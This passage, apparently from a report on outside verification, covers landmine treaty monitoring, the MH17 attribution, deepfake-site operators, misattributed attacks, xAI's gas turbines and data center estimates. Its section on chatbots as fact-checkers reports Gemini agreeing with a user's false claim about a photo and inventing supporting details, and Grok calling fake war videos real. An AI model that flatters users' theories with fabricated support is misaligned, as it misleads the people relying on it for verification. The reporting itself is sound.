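On 16 July 2025 three Thai soldiers on patrol near the Cambodian border stepped on a mine. A week later a soldier lost his leg in another blast, and the two countries then fought for four days. Both countries belong to the treaty, and Thailand accused Cambodia of recently laying PMN-2 mines, a Soviet-designed type that Thailand says it has never stocked.

After the ceasefire, Thai troops reported finding 18 mines at a position that Cambodian soldiers had held, two in the ground and 16 in a sack. Cambodia replied that the mines were old and lay on Cambodian territory, and that nobody had carried out a credible independent investigation.

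A British mine expert who had worked in Cambodia examined photographs for Reuters and judged that the mines had been in the ground for a few months at most. Cambodia suggested that floods and erosion could make old mines look new, but he did not believe that floodwater could clean a mine and rebury it neatly. His assessment is fairly good evidence that the mines were new, but weaker evidence of who laid them, because the Thai army, a party to the conflict, found the mines and controlled access to them. The treaty forbids a member to lay mines even on its own land, so the dispute over territory matters less than it seems.

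Thailand sent a formal request for clarification through the UN secretary-general, and Cambodia answered in October. The Monitor reported the accusation and the denial without deciding between them. In June 2026 Human Rights Watch was still asking the two governments to investigate together, with neutral outsiders if necessary.

### Why mines suit this kind of monitoring

Once its deadlines have passed, a treaty member may not have any mines except a small number kept for training, so researchers do not have to argue about how many are too many. Few promises in AI developers' safety frameworks are as easy to check. But the treaty allows some fragmentation mines if a soldier sets them off by remote control and bans the same devices if a victim sets them off with a tripwire, so a photograph of one in a warehouse may not show a breach.

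Mines also leave evidence that lasts. Iran, which is outside the treaty, claimed to have stopped exporting them in 1997. A few years later, deminers in Afghanistan dug up many hundreds of Iranian mines stamped with the years 1999 and 2000.

The people who find such things are often part of the campaign's worldwide network or in touch with it, because clearing mines and treating victims takes them to the places where such things are found. Campaigners can present the findings to delegates when treaty members meet, which they do at least once a year, usually with a smaller meeting in between. The campaign released the 2025 report on the opening day of that year's main meeting, so diplomats from the accused countries had to face colleagues who had just received it.

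Most members have kept to the treaty. By late 2025, 94 of them had destroyed their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all, and Human Rights Watch counts few known or alleged violations since 1999. It is hard to say how much the Monitor contributed to this, because many governments joined when they were already ready to give up mines. Greece missed its 2008 deadline and still had about 261,000 mines at the end of 2024, despite years of public criticism.

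Few violations are known, but others may have gone undetected. Before 2024 the Monitor had never conclusively documented a transfer of antipersonnel mines from one state to another. The first it confirmed was from the United States to Ukraine, which the US government had announced itself.

### Who pays and who listens

Private donors, nine governments and the Holy See helped pay for the Monitor's work in 2025. The United States is the only government among them that does not belong to the treaty, and its money could go only to research on subjects such as casualties, clearance and help for victims. It did not pay for the chapter on who uses, makes and transfers mines, which criticizes American deliveries of mines to Ukraine. The campaign also condemned those deliveries publicly and held a silent protest at a treaty conference. American funding evidently did not stop the campaign from criticizing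 the United States, though a serious accusation against one of the member states that fund the rest of the work would be a harder test of its independence.

Other pressures are less visible. Some of the campaign's member organizations clear mines, and they need money from donor governments and permission from host governments, which could make them slow to accuse either. The campaign also has a cause to promote, so it has reasons both to publicize violations and to present the treaty as a success.

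Governments nevertheless treat the Monitor as more than a pressure group. Thailand prepared a file on Cambodia for the treaty's compliance committee and gave the campaign a copy. The UN's disarmament research institute hosted the launch of the 2025 report, according to UN News (2025).

### Citizens who report their own government

The campaign says that the Monitor has put "civil society-based verification" into practice. This is close to Rotblat's idea of societal verification by the whole community, but Rotblat, who had left the wartime project to build the atomic bomb, wanted to go further. He hoped that scientists and other citizens would report their own governments, and he proposed that disarmament treaties oblige every member to pass a law making this both a right and a duty.

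The idea was already decades old. In 1958 Seymour Melman, an engineering professor at Columbia University, edited a study of disarmament that discussed "inspection by the people". It included an opinion poll in several countries, in which most people supported a duty to report secret bomb-making, though telling a pollster this is much easier than actually reporting it.

Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, gave a British newspaper photographs and details of the site's weapons work in 1986. Israeli agents abducted him in Rome, and he spent 18 years in prison. Israel had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so he was not reporting a breach of it, but his case shows what an informant can face even in a democracy. The danger is greater in a closed society, where a citizen may have no safe way to contact an international body. A law protecting informants would help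 least in the countries most likely to ignore it, so a lack of reports from those countries is poor evidence that they are complying.

Patriotism is another obstacle, especially in wartime. The deputy director of a Ukrainian demining center told Le Monde in 2025 that he saw no reason for his country to stop laying mines, regardless of the treaty it had ratified.

The Monitor avoids some of these problems because it rarely needs a secret informant. Victims and deminers can describe what they found after the soldiers have gone. Ukrainian soldiers have posted videos of their homemade mines, presumably to boast or raise money, and these provide evidence against their own state. For North Korea, the Monitor has to rely on media reports and the South Korean authorities, who are hardly neutral.

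### When a state no longer wants to comply

In March 2025 the defense ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the treaty because of the threat from Russia, and Finland followed in April. A member that is not at war may leave on six months' notice. The three Baltic states had left by the end of December 2025, and Finland left in January 2026 and Poland in February.

The campaigners could cite statements from the countries' own militaries. Latvia's armed forces had advised against withdrawal in January 2024, and Estonia's top commander had said in December 2024 that it was unnecessary. Finland's military had written in 2022 that it did not regard the mines as a critical capability. The campaign's petition gathered more than 80,000 signatures, and at least 22 member states expressed concern, but all five countries left. These were the first withdrawals in the treaty's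 history, and membership has fallen to 162 even though Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026).

Exposure works on governments that want others to see them as law-abiding, and these five left the treaty lawfully. They did at least leave openly instead of secretly stockpiling mines. That may be partly because they expected to get caught, but a democracy would struggle anyway to hide that it was ordering large numbers of mines and training conscripts to lay them.

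Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because the treaty does not let a country at war withdraw. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead, arguing that Russia's invasion was a fundamental change of circumstances, which can justify suspension under the Vienna Convention, the main agreement on how treaties work. The Landmine Monitor replies that this rule does not apply during armed conflict and cites the convention's Article 73, but that article only leaves open what happens to treaties when hostilities break out. The Monitor's better argument is that the Mine Ban Treaty forbids mines "under any circumstances" and was plainly written with wars in mind. The other members have reaffirmed that Ukraine is still bound, but they have no means of making it comply.

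Finland, Lithuania and Poland have indicated that they will start producing mines. The Monitor's researchers can look for the factories and minefields, as they already do in countries that never joined the treaty, but what they find will no longer be evidence of a breach.

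## Tracing those responsible: flight MH17 and deepfake sites

On 17 July 2014 a missile hit Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, where Ukraine's army was fighting Russian-backed separatists. All 298 people on board died, and Ukraine and Russia each blamed the other side. Five countries, including Ukraine, formed a Joint Investigation Team (JIT) of police and prosecutors, and a Dutch court later tried four suspects. Because the team and the court had legal powers, their findings provide a rare check on an attribution by outside investigators.

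### Following the launcher

The best-known outsiders belonged to Bellingcat, an online investigation group that the British blogger Eliot Higgins had launched days before the crash. People in separatist territory had posted photos and videos of a Buk, a tracked vehicle that carries and fires anti-aircraft missiles. Bellingcat and other volunteers worked out where these were taken by matching the buildings and roads in them to maps and satellite images, a method called geolocation.

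Bellingcat's *MH17 The Open Source Evidence* (2015) describes the route of the Buk missile launcher. A truck carried it east from Donetsk in the morning and reached the town of Snizhne after 1 pm. There the Buk left the trailer and drove south towards farmland under its own power. The missile hit the plane at about 4:20 pm.

Shadows in a photo from the town of Torez suggested it was taken at about 12:30 pm, and local people told visiting reporters they had seen the launcher just after noon. The evidence from Donetsk was less consistent. The magazine Paris Match said its picture was taken at around 11 am, but a blogger's shadow analysis suggested 10 to 10:15.

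Reporters also called a phone number visible on the side of the truck and reached the owner, who said that separatists had taken over his yard. A satellite image from 11:08 that morning showed the yard without the trailer. Investigators' evidence for the launch site included a photo of a smoke trail and reporters' pictures of a field with a burnt corner. The field had looked normal in a satellite image from the day before the crash.

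Some of the material came from Ukraine, a party to the war. Its security service released intercepted phone calls, and its interior ministry published a video from the next morning that showed a Buk in Luhansk, near the Russian border, carrying three missiles instead of the usual four. Outsiders could confirm the video's location, but they could not tell what other calls Ukraine had recorded but not released.

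### From a vehicle to a brigade

In November 2014, less than four months after the crash, Bellingcat's *Origin of the Separatists' Buk* (2014) linked the launcher to Russia's 53rd Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade, based in Kursk. Russian civilians had filmed a military convoy driving from Kursk towards Ukraine that June. One Buk in the convoy had an obscured middle digit in its side number, so Bellingcat called it 3x2. The paint marks and the soot above the exhaust on 3x2 matched those on the Buk in Donetsk.

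Most of the damage to the rubber skirt above the launcher's tracks also matched. One kink did not, but further pictures from Russia showed a tear that bent the skirt outwards at that point. Bellingcat also found more than 200 of the brigade's soldiers on social media. Their photos and posts helped to confirm who had traveled with the convoy.

Bellingcat's *The lost digit* (2016) then tried to identify the missing digit. The brigade's numbering system left three candidates, 312, 322 and 332, and the skirt test matched none of them. The available photos were up to five years older than the convoy, and the skirt of 332 had since been heavily damaged. The researchers then compared six other features, such as the wheels, which come in two designs. Buk 312 had only hollow wheels and 322 had only spoked ones. Buk 332 had one visible hollow wheel, in the same position as on 3x2, and the same S-shaped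 dent.

Bellingcat dropped a test that had failed and chose new ones, which can be a way of getting the answer one wants. But it published the failure and had a plausible reason for it. Though none of the six features was conclusive alone, a different launcher would be unlikely to match all six by chance. If each feature appeared on one launcher in five, independently of the others, only about one launcher in 15,600 would have all six.

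The JIT did its own comparison of many images of Ukrainian and Russian Buks and found only one match, the Buk in the June convoy, according to the Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Update in criminal investigation MH17 disaster* (2018). It reached this conclusion three and a half years after Bellingcat. Westerbeke, Paulissen and Hurst acknowledged in *Speakers text JIT MH17 press meeting 24 5 2018* (2018) that Bellingcat had been first, and explained that evidence fit for a courtroom takes longer to collect and validate.

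Bellingcat had given the JIT its research, so the two investigations were not fully independent, but the JIT also had evidence that Bellingcat lacked. The Dutch police's *Transcript of press conference JIT MH17 on 8 February 2023* (2023) describes transport orders from the mailboxes of several people, including officers of the brigade. The route and number plates in these orders matched the civilians' footage. The JIT still calls the launcher 3X2, so it has confirmed the brigade but not Bellingcat's identification of the launcher as 332.

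Bellingcat also made a poor argument. In May 2015 it announced that Russia had doctored satellite images that seemed to incriminate Ukraine, relying partly on a technique for detecting uneven compression in a picture. A German image expert told Der Spiegel that this was like reading tea leaves. A year later Jeffrey Lewis and his colleagues at the Middlebury Institute, using different software, also concluded that someone had altered the images.

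### What the court took from open sources

In November 2022 the District Court of The Hague sentenced three separatist commanders to life in prison in their absence and acquitted a fourth man. Its *Transcript of the MH17 judgment hearing* (2022) shows that the judges accepted much of the material online investigators had used, including the pictures of the Buk on the road and satellite images of the field.

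Investigators interviewed the man who had photographed the smoke trail from his balcony in Torez, and the Netherlands Forensic Institute examined his camera and memory card. Two more photos of the trail, taken from Snizhne by an unknown photographer, could be located from the landscape in them. Lines drawn from the two towns towards the smoke crossed just west of the village of Pervomaiskyi, where the burnt field was.

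The court also had evidence that volunteers could not have obtained. A protected witness who had fought with the separatists described hearing the launch and then seeing a Buk with one missile missing. The judges trusted his account of the main events but gave little weight to his memory of times and distances. Forensic experts examined metal from the wreckage and from the body of a crew member. Phone mast records showed the escort's phones moving along the same route as the Buk.

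The court needed intercepted calls mainly to establish what each defendant had done. Pictures could show a launcher on a truck, but not who had ordered the escort. The calls showed one commander giving that order and another carrying it out. The fourth defendant had met the convoy in Snizhne, but nobody could establish what he said or did there, and the court found no evidence that he had contributed to the launch.

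The judges concluded that the launcher had come from Russia. They could not establish who had given the order to fire, or why, though the crew had apparently mistaken the airliner for a military plane. The JIT never identified the crew. The court attributed one phone number to a crew member, but nobody had tapped that phone. The JIT did have intercepts of people higher in the chain of command. The Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *JIT MH17 strong indications that Russian president decided on supplying Buk* (2023) reports strong indications that the president himself made that decision, but the JIT did not consider the evidence enough to prosecute anyone else.

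In 2022 Twitter users circulated the names and photos of four soldiers who they claimed had shot down the plane. The four were from the brigade of about 700 people that the evidence had identified. The JIT obtained the material behind the posts, including a 2015 staff list that it already had, and found no indication that any of the four was involved.

Two international bodies ruled against Russia in 2025. On 12 May the council of the UN's civil aviation agency voted that Russia had failed to meet its obligations under air law, the first time the council had decided the merits of a dispute between states, according to ICAO (2025). On 9 July the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for the downing of MH17 and found that it had supplied fabricated information. The court's *Q&A* (2025) explains that its judges referred to the JIT and the Dutch court for the facts. The ruling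 adds legal weight but does not separately confirm what happened.

Russia still denies responsibility. It appealed the aviation ruling to the International Court of Justice in September 2025, according to the American Society of International Law. In November 2026 Russia was still presenting the case as a way to expose bias among the investigators and courts, the Russian news agency Prime reported (ПРАЙМ, *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17*, 2026).

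### The people behind deepfake sites

Tracing a website's operator similarly depends on matching usernames, email addresses and payments that recur in different places.

MrDeepFakes was the best-known site for deepfake pornography, which uses AI to put a real person's face into a sexual video. It had more than 650,000 members, according to the Canadian broadcaster CBC. Its administrators used pseudonyms, but CBC, Bellingcat and the Danish outlets Politiken and Tjekdet found account details that recurred in old forum posts and in data leaked from other websites. These details led them to a person in Canada, whom they named on 7 May 2025 as a key figure behind the site.

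Leaked databases are open sources only in a loose sense, because someone usually stole the data before it became public. They can be strong evidence that one person controlled several accounts, especially when unusual details recur, but they are weaker evidence of that person's role, because several people may run a site together. The identification also came from journalists rather than a court.

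The site had closed a few days before the articles appeared. According to a notice on its home page, it closed because it had permanently lost an essential service provider and had lost data, and it would not return. Press attention and a law against sharing such images, which the US Congress had passed a week earlier, may also have contributed to the closure, but neither appeared in the notice. Closing the site could not remove the copies that users had already saved.

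Following payments has produced less certain results. In 2024 Bellingcat linked several "nudify" services, which use AI to undress people in photos, to a loose network around one called ClothOff. It reported that the services disguised transactions to get past payment companies. The Guardian separately traced ClothOff payments to a London company that claimed to sell products for architects. The company had copied its website text and staff list from another business, and one supposed employee had never heard of it. This was good evidence that the company was a front, but it did not show who ultimately received the money.

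Authorities can demand records that reporters cannot. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudify sites in August 2024, and several of the sites went offline. ClothOff kept operating despite the publicity, and in October 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered its operator to stop processing Italian users' data. Another service, CrushAI, kept placing new ads on Facebook and Instagram after Meta removed earlier ones, and Meta sued the Hong Kong company behind it in June 2025. Removing one copy of a service did little to keep others from appearing, as with the apps that the Tech Transparency Project kept finding in app stores.

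### The wrong suspects in Boston

On 15 April 2013 two bombs killed three people near the finish line of the Boston Marathon. Users of the discussion site Reddit set up a forum to find the bombers and searched photos of the crowd for people with suspicious bags. The New York Post put two young men from such photos on its front page. Neither had anything to do with the attack, and the paper later settled a defamation suit.

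On 18 April the FBI released blurry pictures of the two real suspects. According to The Washington Post, it did so partly to limit the harm to people who had been wrongly accused online. Some users thought that one suspect looked like a student who had been missing for a month. That night others claimed that the police had named him over the radio. This seemed to be official confirmation, but Alexis Madrigal of The Atlantic later searched the recordings and did not find the police naming him. By morning the police had identified two other men. The student was already dead and had no connection with the bombing. Reddit apologized to his family.

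Resemblance to a blurry picture is weak evidence when there are very many candidates. If one young man in 10,000 looks like the suspect, a region with 500,000 young men contains about 50 who do. Bellingcat had photos of each of its three candidate launchers, but the Reddit users had no such list of suspects. Their second line of evidence was a rumor about the resemblance, so it was not independent of the first.

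### The al-Ahli hospital explosion

On the evening of 17 October 2023, an explosion killed many people in the grounds of al-Ahli hospital in Gaza City. The Hamas-run health ministry blamed an Israeli air strike and said 471 people had died. Israel blamed a misfired rocket from Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group. US intelligence agencies agreed with Israel about the cause and estimated 100 to 300 deaths.

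Photos taken the next morning showed burnt cars and a small crater, which did not fit the large bombs that Israel usually dropped from aircraft. Several news organizations also relied on a live Al Jazeera broadcast, in which a bright object over Gaza seemed to break up shortly before the explosion. A week later The New York Times compared the broadcast with footage from other cameras and concluded that the object had most likely come from Israel and had exploded about two miles from the hospital. The analyses that relied on the broadcast had looked like separate confirmations, but this finding undermined all of them because they used the same footage.

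This did not show that Israel had hit the hospital. That November, Human Rights Watch concluded that the cause was apparently a rocket-propelled munition of a kind Palestinian armed groups commonly use. Forensic Architecture, a research group in London, disputed Israel's account, and its early analysis of the crater suggested the munition had come from the Israeli side. The published evidence favors a rocket misfire, but not decisively.

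Speed explains some of the difference from MH17. Reddit users accused the student within hours, and governments and newsrooms took sides on al-Ahli within about a day, while Bellingcat took almost four months to name a brigade. But more time has not settled who was responsible for al-Ahli. The MH17 investigators had missile fragments from the wreckage, a witness from the launch area and images of the launcher from several cameras on the same day. At al-Ahli, the authorities in Gaza produced no remains of the weapon, and independent experts could not examine the site properly. Reliable answers took eight years for MH17, but in Boston the police identified the bombers the next morning.

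### Fabricated images and chatbots as fact-checkers

The separatists and their supporters suggested that someone had faked the MH17 evidence. The Dutch judges found it inconceivable that anyone could have fabricated so much material of different types so quickly and consistently without leaving a trace. Generative AI weakens this argument for pictures, since one person can now make many of them in an afternoon. It weakens the argument much less for phone mast records, a photographer's memory card or metal lodged in a window frame, so investigators who have such evidence as well as pictures have lost less than those who have only pictures.

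Staff of the human rights group WITNESS, writing for the Reuters Institute about AI and OSINT, think that AI video still cannot reproduce a real place well enough to fool a rigorous investigator. Altering a real picture is easier. They took a photo of a shopping center in Kut, Iraq, that had burnt down in July 2025, used AI to restore the building, and added a timestamp from that October. Google's chatbot Gemini responded that the shadows and street activity fitted the false timestamp. It mentioned the fire only when they asked whether the building still looked like that.

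Chatbots can also follow the user's lead. Gemini correctly identified a photo of a missile strike in Kyiv when the WITNESS researchers asked a neutral question. When they said they had read that the photo showed the Los Angeles fires, Gemini agreed and invented supporting details. A chatbot that confirms an investigator's favorite theory may therefore only be repeating it.

The largest test of this came in June 2025, when Israel and Iran were at war and users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, whether posts were true. For *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war*, DFRLab, a digital research lab at the Washington think tank the Atlantic Council, collected about 450,000 posts that Grok had published over four days in English, Arabic and Spanish. It used an AI model to pick out the nearly 130,000 posts about the conflict, almost half of which dealt with misinformation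 and verification.

The researchers graded only some of the 130,000 answers. Their best-known figure comes from Grok's replies about one AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, supposedly in Tel Aviv, which had more than 6.8 million views. Users asked Grok about the video 353 times and got 312 replies. Before X displayed a community note, a correction written by users, 31% of the replies said the video showed real damage at Tel Aviv's airport, and another 3% said the damage was real but at a different airport. Grok sometimes gave opposite answers within the same minute.

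Once the note appeared, Grok cited it 67 times when saying the video was fake, though a few replies still called it real. Grok improved by repeating the findings of people who had already checked the video. It did better on a different rumor, that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent living safely in Israel, consistently saying in more than 170 answers that it could not verify the claim.

These results describe Grok in June 2025, and newer models may make fewer such mistakes. The usual precaution is to check an answer against other sources. Sarah Cammarata, an OSINT trainer quoted in Communications of the ACM's *The AI Spy*, advises doing so two or three times. But those sources must be about the image or video itself. When users asked about a second fake video, of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, Grok sometimes labeled it real and cited accurate reports by CBS News, Newsweek and CNN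 about the war.

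## xAI's gas turbines in Memphis and Southaven

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs its chatbot Grok from a group of data centers called Colossus near the border between Tennessee and Mississippi. To get electricity quickly, it has powered them partly with gas turbines, which work like jet engines and stand outdoors in rows. Anyone in a plane could count them. It has been much harder to settle whether xAI needed permits for them, and by late November 2026 no court had decided whether the company broke the law.

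### What an air permit requires

Under the federal Clean Air Act, a company must get a permit before it builds a large new source of air pollution. In areas that meet federal air standards, a source generally counts as large if it can emit at least 250 tons a year of a regulated pollutant. The company must show by modeling that the source will not raise local pollution above federal limits, and it must install the best available pollution controls. States issue most permits, under plans that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has approved.

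Outside investigators can readily check compliance with these rules. Permits are public, so anyone can see whether a company has one. The threshold also depends on what the equipment could emit, so investigators can work from the number and model of the turbines without measuring any fumes. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, opened a lawsuit with its *Complaint* (2026), which includes such a calculation for xAI's plant in Southaven, Mississippi. The 27 turbines there could generate at least 495 megawatts and emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. This is the plaintiffs' estimate, but it would have to be almost seven times too high for the plant to fall below the 250-ton threshold.

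### Thirty-five turbines in Memphis

xAI announced its first Memphis data center in June 2024 and began installing turbines soon afterwards. Residents noticed them. That August the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a nonprofit law firm working with local groups, asked the county health department for the site's permits. The department found none, according to SELC's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*. In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines.

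On 31 March 2025, SouthWings, a network of volunteer pilots, photographed the site from the air for SELC. The pictures showed 35 turbines. After SELC published them in April, the mayor of Memphis said that only 15 were running. About two weeks later, aerial thermal images commissioned by SELC showed more than 30 in use.

The health department maintained that the turbines did not need permits. When it approved the permit for 15 turbines on 2 July 2025, it also adopted a policy that, according to SELC, allowed companies to run temporary turbines without a permit.

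Accounts of the permit history differ. In *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reports that xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024 and calls the 35 turbines a clear violation of those permits. SELC's dates are more convincing. SELC is a party to the dispute, but it relies on the county's answer to a records request, and Floodlight, the newsroom that filmed the generators in Vineland, also dates the permit to July 2025.

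If xAI had held permits for 15 turbines in 2024, the other 20 of the 35 would have been illegal. But according to SELC's dates, none had a permit when the plane flew over, so either all 35 were illegal or the county was right that they were exempt from needing one.

In June 2025 SELC gave notice on the NAACP's behalf that it would sue, and xAI then removed the unpermitted turbines. The threat may have prompted this, but xAI also needed the turbines less by then, because the local utility was already supplying 150 megawatts and expected to add another 150 that fall. SELC appealed the county's decisions, and in December the local air pollution board dismissed the appeals as moot. Nobody ruled on whether the Memphis turbines had been legal.

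FAS counted 12 turbines in a satellite image of the site from 19 October 2025, three fewer than the permit allowed. Turbines are fairly easy to recognize from above because their exhaust stacks look like circles beside square air filters, all facing the same way. Backup generators look more like plain shipping containers. FAS concluded that xAI was complying with its permit and had changed its behavior.

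The image is good evidence that xAI was keeping to the permitted number of turbines on that day, though it could not show whether their emissions were within limits. Twelve days later, a SouthWings plane photographed 18 turbines without permits at another xAI plant less than ten miles away, which contradicted the broader conclusion about xAI's behavior.

### Hot stacks in Southaven

The second plant is just across the state line in Southaven. MZX Tech bought the land, a former power plant site, in July 2025. The plant was easy to link to xAI because MZX Tech is a wholly owned subsidiary of xAI, and xAI's vice president of operations had told Mississippi's environmental regulator about the plans.

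The first three turbines arrived on 1 August 2025. Residents began complaining about the noise in November, which SELC calls the first public sign that turbines were operating there. In late January 2026 Floodlight flew a drone with a thermal camera over the site, a method that carries legal risks. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reports that 15 of the 27 turbines on site were running, according to experts who analyzed the footage.

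An ordinary photograph can show that a turbine is present, but usually not whether it is running, because burning gas gives off little visible smoke. A thermal camera records the heat that surfaces give off, and a running turbine's exhaust stack is far hotter than anything around it. A hot stack therefore proves that the turbine was burning gas when the image was taken or had only just stopped, but it does not show how long the turbine had been running or what it emitted.

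A thermal count is also a minimum for the number of turbines in regular use. Thermal images from the SouthWings flight of 31 October showed at least nine of the 18 turbines running. Five days later, xAI's consultants told the state that all the turbines of the two main types were operating, which would be 17 of the 18. Floodlight's drone footage showed 15 hot turbines in January, but public records showed that 18 had been in use since at least November. The 12 turbines that appeared cold in the footage were therefore not necessarily new or unused.

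Ordinary pictures were better evidence for some questions. The equipment that removes most nitrogen oxides from turbine exhaust needs a large, boxy duct and a stack about three stories high, so its absence is visible from outside. The NAACP reports that the larger turbines lack this equipment. They inject water to limit emissions instead. Pictures also showed turbines on concrete pads, which cost more than gravel and last longer. The NAACP cites the pads as a sign that xAI meant to stay.

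Mississippi's regulator learned little from the images, because the consultants had been emailing it details of the turbines since August, including their models and arrival dates. The pictures had contradicted a public official in Memphis, but in Southaven they mainly showed the neighbors something already in the state's files. Requests for such files were about as useful as the drone.

### Are turbines on trailers mobile?

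Mississippi's regulator had told xAI in July 2025 that the turbines would not need permits. It considered them mobile, because each sat on a trailer, and temporary, because each would stay for less than 12 months.

The NAACP argues that both grounds are wrong. Mississippi's rules do exempt "mobile sources" from permits, but in federal law the term refers to machines that pollute as they move, such as cars, trains and construction equipment. Under the federal standard for turbines, a turbine is stationary unless it propels itself or is meant to move while working, even if it is mounted on a vehicle. The state's list of 15 exemptions contains none for temporary use.

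In January 2026 the EPA supported this reading in a new rule on turbines, writing that an exemption "could leave these engines subject to no emission standards at all". Floodlight flew its drone nearly two weeks later, and a former head of air enforcement at the EPA who reviewed the footage said it showed "a violation of the law". Mississippi's regulator told Floodlight that the EPA had left permitting decisions to the states and that the rule did not change the regulator's view. The EPA declined to answer questions about xAI's turbines.

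Mississippi approved a permit for 41 turbines at the site in March 2026, but the NAACP still treated the 27 turbines as unpermitted in its complaint the following month. Under the state's rules, a later permit does not excuse earlier illegal construction or operation.

Meanwhile the plant had grown to 57 turbines by June, based on court filings, according to a Mississippi Today report cited in Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026). In July, regulator emails showed 59 turbines without permits, about twice what xAI had admitted (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*). By the end of that month there were 69, according to *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027* (Nguyen, 2026).

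| Date | Turbines at Southaven | Seen running | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August 2025 | 3 | – | Consultants' email to the state |
| 31 October 2025 | 18 | At least 9 | Aerial and thermal photographs |
| Late January 2026 | 27 | 15 | Thermal drone footage |
| June 2026 | 57 | – | Court filings |
| Mid-July 2026 | 59 | – | Regulator emails |
| 31 July 2026 | 69 | – | Removal agreement with the state |

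Publicity had not deterred the company. In the agreement reported on 31 July, xAI, by then part of SpaceX and renamed SpaceXAI, promised the state it would remove all 69 turbines. The first turbines had then been on site for one day less than a year, so their exemption was about to run out even on the state's reading. The company expected the removal to take a year (Campbell, 2026, *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas*). At the end of August it announced that it had shut down 11 turbines (Bennett, 2026, *SpaceXAI says 11 turbines shut down at Southaven facility*). Investigators could check that claim in an afternoon with another thermal flight.

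### When regulators decline to act

By early 2026 nobody seriously disputed that the turbines existed and were running, but neither the state nor the EPA was going to act. In many areas of law that would have ended the matter, but the Clean Air Act lets private parties sue polluters, and nearly every major federal environmental law has a similar provision, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*. In these citizen suits, a court can order the company to comply and impose penalties, which go to the US Treasury.

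The NAACP gave notice of its intent to sue on 13 February 2026 and sued xAI and MZX Tech on 14 April. For most violations the law requires 60 days' notice, which gives the company time to comply and the government time to bring its own case. The NAACP's evidence included the consultants' emails and aerial, thermal and satellite images of the plant.

A plaintiff in federal court has to show that the violation harms it or its members, so images alone would not have been enough to bring the case. The NAACP could cite members who live nearby, including a nurse less than a mile from the turbines who wears earplugs at night because of the noise. A newsroom like Floodlight probably could not have sued based on its footage.

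The maximum penalty is $124,426 a day, or about $57 million for a single violation lasting from the arrival of the first turbines until 30 October 2026. By comparison, New Jersey fined DataOne roughly $1 million. An order to switch off the turbines could matter more to xAI than a fine, and in May the NAACP asked for one while the case was pending.

In June the federal government took the company's side. The Department of Justice's *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) asked the court to let the government join the case as a plaintiff and then end it. Its main argument was that the Constitution gives the executive branch the power to enforce federal law, so a private group may not pursue penalties that the government has chosen to forgo. It also argued that the suit threatened national security. According to a Pentagon official's declaration, Grok had helped US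 forces strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours in one operation. The motion did not try to show that the turbines were legal.

It also put the EPA in an awkward position. The department at first left the agency out of its motion, apparently by mistake, then added the EPA's administrator as a supporter in July, according to *EPA joins DOJ’s legal defense of Musk’s xAI* (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026). Six months earlier, the EPA had written that turbines like these need permits.

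The government's argument has some force, because courts have long described citizen suits as a supplement to public enforcement, and officials may have good reasons for restraint that a local group does not share. But Congress had already let governments block many of these suits by bringing their own case and pursuing it diligently, and neither Mississippi nor the EPA had done so.

On 19 October Judge Debra Brown ruled that the EPA's administrator could join the case but could not end it (The Dispute Index, *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit*, 2026). She wrote that Congress meant people to be able to sue even when governments "may, for whatever reason, decline to enforce" the Clean Air Act (quoted in Planetizen, *Trump does not have free reign to dismiss Clean Air Act violations*, 2026). The Justice Department responded with a claim against the NAACP, seeking a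 declaration that the department can end the suit (Moltzen, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, 2026).

xAI had separately asked the judge to dismiss the case, and on 30 October she refused. She ruled that the turbines are not exempt as mobile sources and that citizen suits are constitutional, as Stan (2026) reports in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*. She accepted that the state regulator had "fairly notified" xAI of its view but held that the court did not have to follow it. A company can thus have a regulator's letter saying that it needs no permit and still have to answer to its neighbors in court.

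The ruling removed one of xAI's main defenses, a year after the first thermal images of the Southaven plant. The NAACP still has to prove that xAI broke the law. If the court sets penalties, xAI's reliance on the state's letter may count in its favor. Earthjustice is one of the two legal groups representing the NAACP, and on 22 November its case page, *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, listed no later ruling.

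## Estimating computing power at AI data centers

Estimating a data center's computing power is harder than counting gas turbines in a good aerial photograph, because the chips are indoors and investigators have to infer their number from the equipment outside. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) announced what is probably the most detailed public attempt, a database in which the research group estimates the size of AI data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements. It started with 13 large sites in the United States, and by late November 2026 Epoch AI was tracking 99 sites, some of them abroad.

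For each site, the database gives the IT power, which is the electrical power in megawatts that the computing equipment can use, excluding cooling and other overheads. It also gives the computing capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. Investigators can estimate IT power fairly well from images, but converting it to H100-equivalents requires knowing or guessing which chips are inside.

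### Finding and recognizing a site

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the search for data centers usually starts from a company announcement, a news story, a social media post or someone else's database. The researchers first learned of Amazon data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, from the New York Times. They then looked through satellite images of the county, found a large patch of freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings there because they resembled an Amazon data center in Indiana. The researchers also find some sites by accident, such as the Amazon and Microsoft sites they came across while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in New Albany, Ohio.

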